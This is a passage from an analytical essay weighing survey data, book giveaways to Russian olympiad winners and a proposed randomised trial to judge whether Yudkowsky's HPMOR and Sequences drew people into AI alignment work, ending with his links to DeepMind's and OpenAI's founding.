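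In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 22.1 per cent of respondents had come to the site through HPMOR, nearly as many as the 22.4 per cent who had been around since Overcoming Bias. More than half had read every chapter of the novel published by then. Only about a quarter had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, the essays on which Yudkowsky had built the site, and 8.4 per cent had not heard of them before the survey.

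Most respondents did not consider AI the most likely catastrophe either. When Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, 13.5 per cent chose unfriendly AI, putting it third behind an engineered pandemic (23 per cent) and environmental collapse (14.5 per cent). Respondents gave an average of $309 a year to Yudkowsky's institute and CFAR, but at least three quarters gave nothing, so a few large donors account for the average. Yudkowsky had said that he expected to recruit only a fraction of the rationalists, and the survey found that the fraction was small.

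The survey also offers a little evidence on whether the essays trained readers or just attracted people who already thought that way. Alexander asked respondents to guess Thomas Bayes's birth year to within 20 years and say how confident they were. People who put their chances at about 50 per cent were right about 17 per cent of the time. He then looked only at people with at least two years in the community and a decent number of upvotes, and they were just as overconfident. This is weak evidence, because it was a single trivia question and the previous year's results had been encouraging. Still, overconfidence is one of the few biases a survey can measure easily, and in this case long exposure to LessWrong didn't seem to help.

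Alexander also didn't know how many readers LessWrong had, which is a bigger problem for calculating a percentage. Friends of his who were close to the community hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it, and about half of the respondents had never written anything on the site. The novel must have had a far larger audience than LessWrong, and many of its readers presumably never looked at the author's other work. The share of *all* HPMOR readers who went into AI is therefore almost certainly well below 3.3 per cent, though nobody can say how far below.

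### The same questions since then

The number of responses to LessWrong surveys has varied widely. It peaked in 2016, when 3,083 people answered between 24 March and 1 May, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. ("Diaspora" refers to the many users who had by then moved to other blogs.) Only 61 people took a demographic survey in 2020. A rationalist meetup organiser who posts as Screwtape then revived the surveys, which drew 186 responses for 2022, 558 for 2023 and 279 for 2024.

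| | 2012 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,195 | 558 | 279 |
| Mean age | 27.8 | 30.5 | 32 |
| Students | 40.7% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Came to LessWrong through HPMOR | 22.1% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 24.9% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| Worked in or studied AI | 3.3% | 15.6% | 15.4% |

The bottom row shows that the share of respondents in AI was nearly five times as high in the 2024 survey as in the 2012 one. The number of people in AI rose from 39 to 82, then fell to 41. The share was higher in 2024 because far fewer people responded, so it doesn't by itself show that Yudkowsky's plan worked.

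The share might have risen even if the writings recruited nobody. AI grew from a small research subject into a big industry, so any group of programmers would have more AI people in it by 2023. LessWrong also filled up with technical posts on alignment, a change that respondents in 2023 mildly favoured, rating it 6.7 out of 10 on average. Alignment researchers now read the site because their colleagues post there, and in those cases the job came before the reading. People who came for philosophy or self-improvement and got tired of the AI posts have presumably left and don't fill in the surveys.

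The Sequences row has a similar problem. Screwtape suspects that in years with few respondents the survey mainly reached people who were very keen on LessWrong, and such people have usually read the essays. His suspicion seems right, because 27 per cent of respondents in 2024 said they had written a post good enough for the site's front page, and the share must be lower among ordinary readers.

It is harder to explain away the ageing of respondents, whose mean age rose by about four years while the share of students halved. *2022 Survey Results* already reported a student share of only 20.3 per cent. If the typical reader used to be an undergraduate choosing a career and is now a 32-year-old with a job, the site has fewer readers at the stage Turner was at when he found it. The survey can't show whether the students left or only stopped responding.

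HPMOR was the largest single source of referrals in both 2023 and 2024, years after its last chapter appeared. Screwtape wondered if this was because of long-standing members who had read it as it came out, and so looked separately at 2023 respondents with no more than five years in the community. The novel still led, with 21.5 per cent against 18.5 per cent for Alexander's blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten. Among people who had joined within a year of the 2024 survey, nine had come through the blogs and eight through the novel, though these numbers are very small.

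The 2024 survey dealt more directly with careers than the earlier ones. Screwtape asked whether respondents had ever found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community. Thirty-four said yes (12.7 per cent of those who answered), and 17 more weren't sure how much the community had to do with it. The jobs could be of any kind, and some of the 34 were presumably employers. Sixty-two respondents said they were members of the AI alignment community, and another 75 said "sorta". Only 41 gave AI as their field, so many who identify at least partly with the alignment community don't describe their work as AI.

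Screwtape ran the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) from December 2025 into January 2026 and hoped to write up the answers by the end of January. LessWrong's *Surveys* index page has entries up to February 2026, but its latest results are for 2024.

### The people Open Philanthropy asked

The most useful evidence about people working in the field is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who worked on community-building grants there, designed and analysed it with Claire Zabel, who led that programme. They wanted to know which projects had helped people into "longtermist priority work", so that they could fund more projects like them. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future matters enormously. In practice the work was mostly on risks from advanced AI, preventing engineered pandemics, or building up effective altruism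 and related communities. AI safety researchers were therefore only part of the sample, and the published rankings do not separate them from other respondents.

Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite to this survey by asking advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and rationality community-building for suggestions. The advisers suggested people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and whom they had first noticed or come to think more highly of since mid-2017. As a test, Open Philanthropy told the advisers that they should be willing to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation if that would stop the person from being magically barred from the field. It invited 242 people and offered them $200 each. About 89 per cent, or 217 people, answered, and Rose guesses that the survey took them around three hours.

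Such a high response rate shows only that the sample represents the invitation list. A good researcher whom none of the advisers knew could not have been on that list. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about, and the leaders of several of those organisations, including MIRI and CFAR, had commented on the draft questions. A list of a field's notable people drawn up by a well-connected circle that includes rationalists will probably contain too many who came in through the rationalist community and too few who came from ordinary university departments.

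Open Philanthropy found that 61 per cent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working on one. Sixty-eight per cent had studied science, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. The respondents had broadly the same technical background as those in Alexander's 2012 survey, but better credentials.

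Rose and Zabel also weighted respondents by the expected value of their careers, as estimated by a small group of advisers. Two people with a weight of 50 counted for as much as one with a weight of 100. Most respondents got less than 100 and a few got far more. Rose was uneasy about grading people like this and called the numbers guesses. The weights tended to favour people who had been around longer and had achieved more. Leaving out the lowest-weighted 30 per cent or so barely changed the main results. This suggests that errors in the lowest weights mattered little, but it doesn't show whether the very high weights were sensible.

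### Four ways to measure an influence

Rose and Zabel began with open questions, asking respondents to think back over their lives since age 11 and write down whatever had made them likely to do more good than their siblings or classmates. Respondents then picked the four most important items. This produced 867 listings, which could be anything from a blog to a supportive family, medical school or, in Rose's example, "my mom". About 38 per cent of the listings named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion forum. One measure of an influence is its share of all 867 listings.

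Rose also read through everything respondents had written and counted how many mentioned each influence at all, whether or not it made their final four.

After that came a list of 34 organisations, works and meeting places from effective altruism and its surroundings. For each one, respondents chose an answer on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot", with at most three uses of each extreme. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into "impact points":

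- slightly helped: +1; helped: +3; helped a lot: +10
- slightly hindered: −1; hindered: −3; hindered a lot: −10

People could tick more than one box, in which case Rose took the average. Someone who said that LessWrong had both slightly hindered and helped them gave it (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point. An influence *i* then got this share of the total:

share(*i*) = Σ *w*(*r*) × *v*(*r*, *i*) / Σ Σ *w*(*r*) × *v*(*r*, *j*)

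Here *w*(*r*) is the weight of respondent *r*, and *v*(*r*, *i*) is the number of points *r* gave to influence *i*. The numerator sums over respondents, and the denominator sums over respondents and all influences *j*, including a few that respondents wrote in. One respondent with a weight of 100 who says "helped a lot" contributes 1,000, as much as a hundred respondents with a weight of 10 who each say "slightly helped".

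Finally, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most. The fourth measure was each item's share of those votes.

The answers depended a good deal on how Rose and Zabel asked the question. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they answered without one. Local and student groups for effective altruism ranked first or joint first without the list and fourth or seventh with it. Rose examined 50 respondents closely and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves. They had named one organisation or book among the most important things in their whole life, then ranked a different one above it when choosing from the list. A list may remind people of things they had forgotten, but it may also lead them to answer the easier question of whether they like the organisation.

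Unprompted answers also have a weakness, because there are so few of them. Before weighting, CFAR ranked fourth among the named influences by top-four listings, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents had listed it. A couple of people answering differently could have moved it several places. Rose recommended giving all four measures about equal weight.

None of the measures captures a chain of events very well. If Turner had filled in such a form, he might have ticked "helped a lot" for his internship at CHAI and something milder for a Harry Potter story, though without the story he might never have heard of the internship. Another respondent might give more credit to the first book they read, because it makes a better story. Respondents assign the points years later, and they have no particular reason to base them on what would have happened without each influence.

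### How Yudkowsky's writing did

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed Yudkowsky's works in the top tier of influences, those that did well on most of the measures. That tier also included the works of Nick Bostrom and of Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about giving to the poor helped inspire effective altruism. The rest of the tier was 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. LessWrong was in the second tier with CFAR and OpenAI. Influences in that tier did very well on some measures and much less well on others.

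LessWrong's second-tier placing is a little more impressive given that Rose and Zabel had told respondents to count the site separately from Yudkowsky's writing. The placing therefore reflects only the site's other authors, its discussions and whatever else people got from it. CFAR and MIRI were also separate items, and credit for programmes they ran together, such as AI Risk for Computer Scientists, was split equally between them. Rose classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. The total for all ten would show what the movement did for these people much better than any single score, but outsiders can't calculate it because Open Philanthropy published scores only for the top ten items on each measure, to avoid shaming the others on shaky evidence.

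The top tier wasn't far above everything else. No item got more than 10 per cent of the impact points, and the best got about 40 times as many as the worst. Rose and Zabel had thought beforehand that a few projects might be more than a hundred times as important as the rest. The results don't support the view that AI safety owes its existence to one man's blog, or the view that the blog was of minor importance.

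Respondents gave 20 to 30 per cent of the credit to books, blogs and articles by everybody on the list combined, 60 to 70 per cent to organisations, and most of the rest to meetup groups and forums. On the one measure that also let respondents credit people they had dealt with directly, organisations got about 40 per cent, individuals 30, writing 15 and groups 10. That fits the stories of Turner and Nanda, who discovered the subject through reading but entered the field through other people.

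The figures probably overstate the influence of organisations somewhat, because people easily feel grateful to an employer. OpenAI, the obvious example, did much better on the weighted measures than on the unweighted ones, since its staff tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they could do. That may well have been true (the survey predates the departures that led to Anthropic), but it doesn't explain how those people came to care about AI. A reader of the Sequences who later worked at OpenAI would have been giving points to both, and the job was the more recent influence.

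Rose thinks that most of the influence the survey recorded happened between 2015 and 2018. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences by 2009 and HPMOR by early 2015, and the invitations favoured people who had become prominent since mid-2017. Someone like Soares, who read the essays in 2012 and was running MIRI three years later, was too early to be typical of this sample. The survey therefore probably misses much of the writings' influence at its peak, which makes Yudkowsky's place in the top tier more impressive than it would be for an author in mid-career.

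The choice of respondents biases the survey in the opposite direction. Nearly all of them were success stories, as Rose says, so the survey, like the personal accounts, misses almost everyone the Sequences put off. If the Sequences drew in a hundred people and put off three hundred, the survey would find some of the hundred and almost none of the three hundred. Neither weighting nor a better response rate can correct this, because the missing people were never on any list the survey could have drawn on.

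The survey is also old for this field. It closed two years before the release of ChatGPT, after which students no longer needed a blog or fan fiction to hear that AI might be dangerous. Its results describe people who were entering the field while AI safety was still obscure, so they are a poor guide to how newcomers in 2026 entered it.

### Where they first heard of it

Rose also asked how people had first come across these ideas, defined broadly to include effective altruism, rationality and Bostrom's work on threats to human survival. The median respondent had been 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015. Just over a quarter had been 18 or younger, and 9 per cent had been 16 or younger. When asked what age would have been best for them personally, respondents said 16 on average. This is weak evidence for recruiting at schools, because people who are glad of how their lives turned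 out tend to wish they had started sooner, but funders of programmes for teenagers could still find it encouraging.

Rose read each person's account of their first encounter and gave it one or more labels, which took some judgement. If a friend mentions HPMOR in passing, and the respondent reads the whole novel and ends up spending evenings on LessWrong, Open Philanthropy counts the novel as the source. If the friend spends weeks talking the respondent through the arguments, the friend is the source. By that rule, "personal contact" was the most common first encounter. About 36 per cent of respondents had a friend, partner or relative involved, even if only to pass on a link.

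LessWrong and HPMOR accounted for a somewhat larger share in Rose's survey than in the 2020 EA Survey, an open survey of effective altruists that the research group Rethink Priorities ran and that had about ten times as many respondents. Rationalist writing may have been particularly good at producing people who work on AI and similar risks, as opposed to donors and sympathisers. Or some of Rose's advisers may have been rationalists who suggested their friends. The gap could also easily be luck, since it is modest and the groups are small. One commenter calculated that although 4 per cent of Rose's respondents cited a class at school or university, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 2.1 and 7.7 per cent.

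Thirteen of the 217 respondents said they found two sets of ideas separately, often rationality and effective altruism, and only later learned that the two were connected. Rose hadn't asked about this and suspects it happened to many more. Without HPMOR, these people would still have had another route to the ideas.

### More dislike than for other influences

Respondents were more often negative about rationalist organisations, writings and meeting places than about other influences. Rose excluded neutral answers and calculated the share of the rest that were positive. Many of the 34 influences scored 100 per cent. The ten rationalist ones tended to score lower, both on how respondents felt about them and on whether respondents said they had been helped or hindered. However, some rationalist influences scored very well, and the lowest score (17 per cent) was for a non-rationalist one.

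Rose and Zabel encouraged criticism by telling respondents that a gut feeling was worth reporting even without evidence for it. That makes the total amount of criticism hard to interpret, but respondents had the same encouragement for all 34 items, so it can't explain why the rationalist items got worse responses than the others.

Dislike was also more common than harm. For all but a few influences, negative ratings made up less than a tenth of the impact points, and a respondent could find LessWrong irritating and still give it ten points. Of the four measures behind the tiers, only the impact points subtracted for harm, and none reflected dislike.

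The complaints are more troubling because they came from people one would expect to like the material that brought them together. Everyone in the sample had ended up in or near this kind of work, most were deeply involved in effective altruism, and people close to Open Philanthropy thought highly of them. People whom the rationalists had put off completely wouldn't have been in the sample, so technical people in general probably liked these influences less than the respondents did. The survey doesn't show how much less. Rose also didn't publish the reasons for the negative ratings, which could include Yudkowsky's tone, his arguments, the community's habits or a bad experience at a workshop.

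### What the effective altruism surveys can add

Surveys of effective altruists have also asked people where they first heard of the movement, and LessWrong has been one of the standard answers. These figures aren't a very good substitute for the missing ones on alignment researchers.

Being introduced to effective altruism differs from entering alignment research, since the movement also works on global poverty and farm animals. A reader who goes from HPMOR to LessWrong counts as an introduction through LessWrong whether they end up at a charity that hands out malaria nets or at DeepMind. The 2020 EA Survey also had no category for HPMOR, and respondents' comments show that people who came through the novel tended to tick LessWrong.

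Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because new channels can reduce LessWrong's *share* of introductions even if the number of people it introduces stays the same. In 2020 many people heard about effective altruism from podcasts, especially Sam Harris's. Podcasts had introduced about 7 per cent of all respondents to that year's survey, but only 3 per cent of those who got involved before 2017. By the 2024 survey, 55 per cent of respondents had first heard of the movement through outreach, such as an advertisement or a book that an effective altruist had written for that purpose.

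New arrivals also take years to become researchers. Rose estimates that two to four years usually passed between a respondent's first encounter with these ideas and when an adviser would consider recommending that person. Rethink Priorities found something similar among people working for effective altruist organisations, only about a fifth of whom had joined the movement after 2017. Even if LessWrong had stopped introducing people to these ideas in 2018, its former readers would have kept entering research jobs well into the 2020s.

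A survey of effective altruists also leaves out alignment researchers who want nothing to do with effective altruism, and there may be quite a few of them. In Screwtape's 2024 survey of LessWrong users, 26 per cent said they belonged to the movement and 43 per cent said they did not, on a site where more than half felt at least some attachment to the alignment community.

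## Free copies of the novel for olympiad winners

At least two groups have offered free copies of HPMOR to winners of science olympiads, the contests in which the best school students compete at mathematics, programming or a science. Surveys and personal accounts start with people who had already found the writings, whereas the organisers of a giveaway choose who is offered the book and can in principle look those people up ten years later. Neither group intended to run an experiment, but their giveaways are the nearest thing to a deliberate test of the novel as a recruiting tool.

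### The 2019 grant

In early 2019 Mikhail Yagudin, of the group EA Russia, asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give HPMOR to contestants at that year's European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and at the International Mathematical Olympiad planned for St Petersburg in 2020. He expected to reach about 200 students at the first and 450 at the second, or about $43 per student. The organisers would give each student the whole novel, in four hardcover volumes, as a prize.

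The fund recommended this grant in the same round as Alex Turner's, and one of its managers, Oliver Habryka, wrote up both. Habryka also led the team that runs LessWrong, so he was not a neutral judge of the novel, but he published his reasons at length. He considered how reading HPMOR affects people, whether olympiad contestants were a good audience for it, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the project.

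Habryka's evidence for the book's effects came mostly from people he knew. He wrote that a substantial number of the top people in his community had come in through HPMOR and gave it much of the credit for how they approached the long-term future. Some of them sat on the fund's committee, and others were getting grants in that round. He also pointed to the novel itself, which follows the thoughts of a character who forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. Yudkowsky built the plot so that readers could work out what was going on before the end, and many did. Habryka thought this gave people practice at treating the universe as something they could understand.

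That is a decent account of what a reader *could* get from the book. The evidence from the community is weaker because he was counting people who had stayed, which is also the problem with the personal accounts. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read the novel. Even if several hundred of them had joined the community and taken up work on the long-term future, that would be roughly one reader in a thousand.

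His argument for choosing this audience was stronger. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence and, he thought, weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. Most contestants were young enough that they had not yet picked a university. Those who liked the book could go on to SPARC or ESPR, which already took such students. Another supporter of the grant cited a 2018 finding by the economists Agarwal and Gaule that olympiad gold medallists are fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best American departments. If alignment needs a mathematical breakthrough, a single recruit from this group could justify the whole print run. But some students this able would eventually have found AI safety without the books.

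Habryka called the team the weakest link. He didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. He was reassured partly because he understood that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. Mikhail Samin, who ran that printing, has since said that the claim of coordination was false and that he was surprised to learn about the grant in 2019.

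### Was it recruitment?

A commenter called Morgan objected that the grant fell far short of the standard of evidence that effective altruists advertise. Morgan argued that if the aim was to bring olympiad winners into effective altruism, some cheaper books were actually about it and a link to a Peter Singer talk would be free, and that if the aim was to teach reasoning, these students had just shown that they were among the best young reasoners in the world. Morgan also thought a newcomer who saw the grant would be "utterly disenchanted" with the movement.

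Habryka replied that he was not trying to recruit for effective altruism, and that trying to persuade high school students to join would be actively bad. He wanted to help them think about the long-term future and meet others with similar interests. Another supporter of the grant said he had known many students at Oxford who could compute very well but couldn't apply the mathematics or say precisely what they had done. He thought the novel taught some people this skill, and considered the grant one of the safest on the list.

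Yagudin's application makes Habryka's distinction harder to accept. He promised that the gift would let the effective altruism or rationalist communities "establish initial contact with about 650 gifted students", and proposed including a CFAR leaflet with the books. When Morgan complained that the novel had too little to do with effective altruism, Yagudin answered that he hoped the leaflet and the camps would make up for that. He also said that he had not approached the olympiad organisers as an effective altruist because of the reputational risks. The organisers had read and liked HPMOR, which he thought had helped a lot in getting them to agree to any gift at all. They may well have been happy with the plan, but a prize that also serves to make first contact with the winners is a form of recruitment, even if nobody asks them to join anything.

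Habryka wrote that adults who try to change the course of a minor's life should respect the minor's autonomy and avoid social pressure. As a safeguard, he relied on the olympiads, which have long experience of looking after teenagers, to make sure this happened.

People also argued over whether anyone would read 2,000 pages that they hadn't asked for. One commenter would have found two kilograms of unsolicited books a nuisance. Others preferred the booklet of the first 17 chapters that CFAR gave out at its workshops. Habryka had lent his own printed set to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the novel from a link. Booklets had worked less well for him. Rob Bensinger, who edited the e-book of the Sequences, liked the idea of trying both formats at some point to see if one was obviously better, but Yagudin said there was no time for it before Kyiv.

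### What the students received

The fund did not end up paying for the books. The grant needed approval from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that made the fund's payments. According to *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund's list of grants for the round, a private donor decided to pay before the Centre had reached a decision.

It isn't clear how many students got a book. Samin later said that the 2020 olympiad was cancelled and that Yagudin's team should have returned most of the money. He was wrong about the cancellation. IMO's *Russian Federation*, the contest's own page on Russia, lists 2020 as a "distributed" olympiad administered from St Petersburg, and 2021 as another. But the winners of a distributed contest don't gather in one place where they could be handed books. Samin has estimated that posting a set of the novel from Russia to another country costs $40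 to $100. Sending 450 sets abroad would therefore have cost $18,000 to $45,000 in postage alone, compared with $28,000 for the whole project. The larger of the two planned handouts may never have happened in anything like its original form, so the 2019 grant provides little evidence of how the novel affects olympiad winners.

### Samin's 21,000 sets

The Russian printing was much bigger. Samin's team raised 11 million roubles from the public, then a record for Russian crowdfunding, to print the novel in three volumes. The team announced this in *We give the book "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking"*, which prog.world reposted in translation. Samin wrote in *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian* that he had printed 21,000 sets, sent 11,000 to backers and wanted ideas for the rest.

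The team had promised some of these copies to school and university students who had won olympiads, and began sending them in December 2022. Winners filled in a form, and a courier brought the books. The form came with recommendations from a literary critic, a coach of Moscow's mathematics team and the head of a machine learning research group. The team said in its announcement that it wanted to spread the novel among talented people because it popularises critical thinking and effective altruism. Winners in mathematics and computer science could also get *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the alignment problem.

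Samin expected talented people to read the novel, pass it to friends and pick up some of its values. Emails would then introduce them to careers advice from 80,000 Hours and to particular causes, and some would get involved. He based this on the fact that most Russian effective altruists, many of them by then in full-time jobs or independent research, had discovered effective altruism through HPMOR and then the Sequences. He also hoped to get copies to students at the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading Russian route into machine learning. He thought that if more people in such positions understood alignment, they might help prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race.

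In the first stage, Samin's team had given the novel to about 1,500 olympiad winners by January 2025, including more than 60 medallists from the international contests in mathematics and informatics, according to *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* (2025). The team had also sent 2,126 sets to public libraries. After running out of money from the public, it had spent about 2.2 million roubles of its own, though delivery cost only around $5 a set.

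The later stages hardly happened. Samin had contact details for all 1,500 winners but no time to use them, and other Russian-speaking effective altruists were busy too. The only follow-up he reported was an email about the Atlas Fellowship to some recipients who were still at school, a couple of whom became fellows. He thought most Russian-speaking alignment researchers would do more good by going through the list of medallists and offering the promising ones a call than by continuing their research.

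The number of these 1,500 people who end up in alignment research won't show whether the free copies worked. The plan depended on emails and calls that nobody made, so a low number wouldn't mean that the novel failed. Every winner had also asked for the books, usually after seeing the endorsements, and some had already read the novel. People who filled in a form to get 1,900 pages of rationalist fiction were more likely than other medallists to take an interest in AI risk, even without the free copies.

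### Ten out of ten

Samin returned to the subject in May 2026 with a short LessWrong post, *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*. He had asked the AI model Claude to make a web page presenting his team's statistics, and he warned that the page might be wrong about details other than the data. Over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. Samin had 5,500 sets left.

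His post gives neither the number of people who answered nor the response rate. The number who loved the novel could be more than 750 if all 1,500 winners replied, or as low as 31 if only 60 did. People who enjoyed a free book are also more likely to answer a question about it than people who gave up on it.

Even a perfect response rate would only show that olympiad winners who want to read HPMOR tend to like it. Liking a novel is much easier than pursuing a career in alignment, which means years of study and turning down other jobs. The plot also has no AI in it, so a reader can love HPMOR without learning that its author was worried about AI.

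### Two medallists disagree

Two people who said they had won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad replied to Samin's 2025 request for help. One had got into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and found the plan "extremely reasonable". The other thought that medallists were not an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. These replies are weak evidence, because the first person can't know what would have happened without the book and the second was giving an opinion about other people.

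Samin replied that approximately everyone of Russian origin now working on AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR. A gold medallist in informatics had contacted him days before, while working through ARENA, a training course in alignment engineering. Even if Samin is right, a funder can't tell from this how many extra researchers another thousand copies would produce.

One critic mistook Samin's books for those in the 2019 grant and called them a poor use of grant money. This was unfair, since effective altruist funders hadn't paid for Samin's printing. It is still reasonable to ask whether the books are worth their cost, and the answer depends almost entirely on how many recipients enter alignment research because of them. At $43 a set, if one recipient in a hundred does, each extra researcher costs $4,300. By comparison, Turner's grant paid $30,000 for part of one student's time. If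 only one recipient in ten thousand does, each extra researcher costs $430,000. The evidence from the two giveaways doesn't rule out either rate.

The other objection was to the approach itself. A LessWrong commenter wrote that the plan "screams 'cult tactic'", and asked whether effective altruism was supposed to find high-value people to help its own community or high-value projects to help everyone else. Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably the most important problem humanity has faced, and to be able to work on it if they chose to. That seems a fair answer for an adult who asked for the book, but a less comfortable one for a 16-year-old, particularly as Samin preferred giving books directly to students over stocking school libraries because he then had their contact details. His project also lacked the safeguard Habryka had counted on in 2019, which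 was having an olympiad as an intermediary between the students and the people who hoped to recruit them.

### A trial that could measure the effect

A lottery would control for self-selection. Olympiad winners would apply for a free book as they do now, with a parent's consent if they are under 18, and say whether they have already read HPMOR and what they plan to study. A computer would pick half at random to get the novel, and the rest would get something of similar value, such as a good popular mathematics book. Both groups would have wanted HPMOR, so on average they would differ only in whether they were sent it.

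Researchers who don't know who got which book look up everyone's job and publications after five years and again after ten. Public records are better than a questionnaire because people who went into unrelated fields may not reply. The researchers should define alignment research in advance and count capabilities work separately, since people who go into AI because of a book might do either.

The trial would have to be large, because so few people enter the field. Suppose that 1 per cent do so without the book and 2 per cent with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

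n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.02. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people in each group and 4,600 in total. The expected number of alignment researchers would then be roughly 23 in one group and 46 in the other. If researchers lose track of a fifth of the participants, they need to start with about 5,800.

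If Yagudin's 650 contestants had been split in half, a doubling would have meant about three researchers in one group and six or seven in the other, a difference that could easily appear or disappear by chance. A trial with Samin's 1,500 recipients and a comparison group of 1,500 more would have had around a 60 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Samin has enough books left for the full trial, but not enough winners. At the pace of his first two years, finding 4,600 applicants would take more than six years, and the five-year results would come in the late 2030s.

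A worse difficulty is that HPMOR is free online. Samin's announcement links to the full text, so applicants who lose the lottery can still read it. Suppose that 60 per cent of those who get the book read it, that 20 per cent of the others read it anyway, and that reading it raises the chance from 1 to 2 per cent. The rates in the two groups would then be 1.6 and 1.2 per cent, a difference of only 0.4 percentage points, and the trial would need about 13,500 people in each group. Olympiad students also know one another and lend books. Randomising whole schools or training camps would reduce the lending but require even more people.

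A trial could get an answer sooner by measuring a more common outcome than a research career, such as applying for an alignment course. If 5 per cent of winners would apply within two years without the book and 10 per cent with it, about 430 people in each group would be enough, ignoring the problem that anyone can read the text for free. Applying for a course is far from doing research, but it is considerably closer than rating the novel ten out of ten.

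Samin could also look up his existing 1,500 recipients and count how many went into AI. The LessWrong surveys could not provide that count for a known set of readers. It wouldn't show what the book caused, because there is no comparison group and many of the recipients are still students.

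## Readers who went on to build AI

A trial of the novel would have to count capabilities work separately because Yudkowsky's writings present a reason to build advanced AI before a reason to fear it.

He starts by claiming that thinking is a physical process, so a machine could do it, and in time do it better than people. He then describes an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that is good at designing AI could improve itself and leave everyone else behind, so whoever builds it first may decide the future. He makes both points before arguing that the machine would probably be a disaster. *DoomsdAI*, the Indian paper DT Next's reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, gives his two main reasons. One is orthogonality, the idea that a system doesn't become kinder as it becomes smarter. The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that a powerful machine may harm people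 in pursuit of a goal that has nothing to do with them.

A reader in 2009 who believed in an intelligence explosion, but not in the disaster predicted to follow, would see AI as the most important invention in history and one that hardly anyone else took seriously. A reader who believed both could still decide to build AI, reasoning that someone was going to and that it had better be a person who understood the danger.

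Yudkowsky once thought much like this. He set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do everything a human brain can. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who met him as a teenager, told the Times that Yudkowsky seemed to think he was the only person on the planet smart enough to do it. His 2009 recruiting plan still ended with switching on a Friendly AI. Readers who founded companies rejected his standard of caution, but his essays already contained the idea that the right people should build AGI first.

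### DeepMind's first investor

The best-documented link between Yudkowsky's circle and an AI company is with DeepMind. In 2010 its founders, the 34-year-old neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain, were looking for money to build AGI when few people were interested in AI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky, and that he introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

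Thiel also gave early money to Yudkowsky's institute, as the New Statesman (2025) mentions in a scathing piece about Yudkowsky. *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, reports that Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky there. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that their institute organised the conference where Hassabis and Legg met their first big funder.

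Nobody seriously disputes that Yudkowsky helped Hassabis reach Thiel, but it is less clear how much his help mattered. Hassabis told the Times that he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and planned to win him over by talking about chess. Someone that determined might well have reached Thiel, or another rich investor, without Yudkowsky. But there were few such investors in 2010, and another year of searching could have been expensive for a company with no product.

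Yudkowsky's introduction is also weak evidence for the influence of reading. Legg and Hassabis wanted to build AGI before they asked him for anything. He gave them access to a small circle where people with an unusual ambition could find a backer who didn't think it strange.

Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders wholeheartedly believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, saw no contradiction in this. He said the goal was to reduce the technology's downsides, not to eliminate the technology or pause its development.

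### Musk, Altman and the start of OpenAI

About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk in the SpaceX cafeteria. Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, the warning left Musk speechless, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

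Google then bought DeepMind for $650 million, which left Musk without a say in the company. In July 2015 he quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, over whether machines would destroy humanity or improve on it. A few weeks later he had dinner with Sam Altman and several researchers, and by the end of the year they had started OpenAI.

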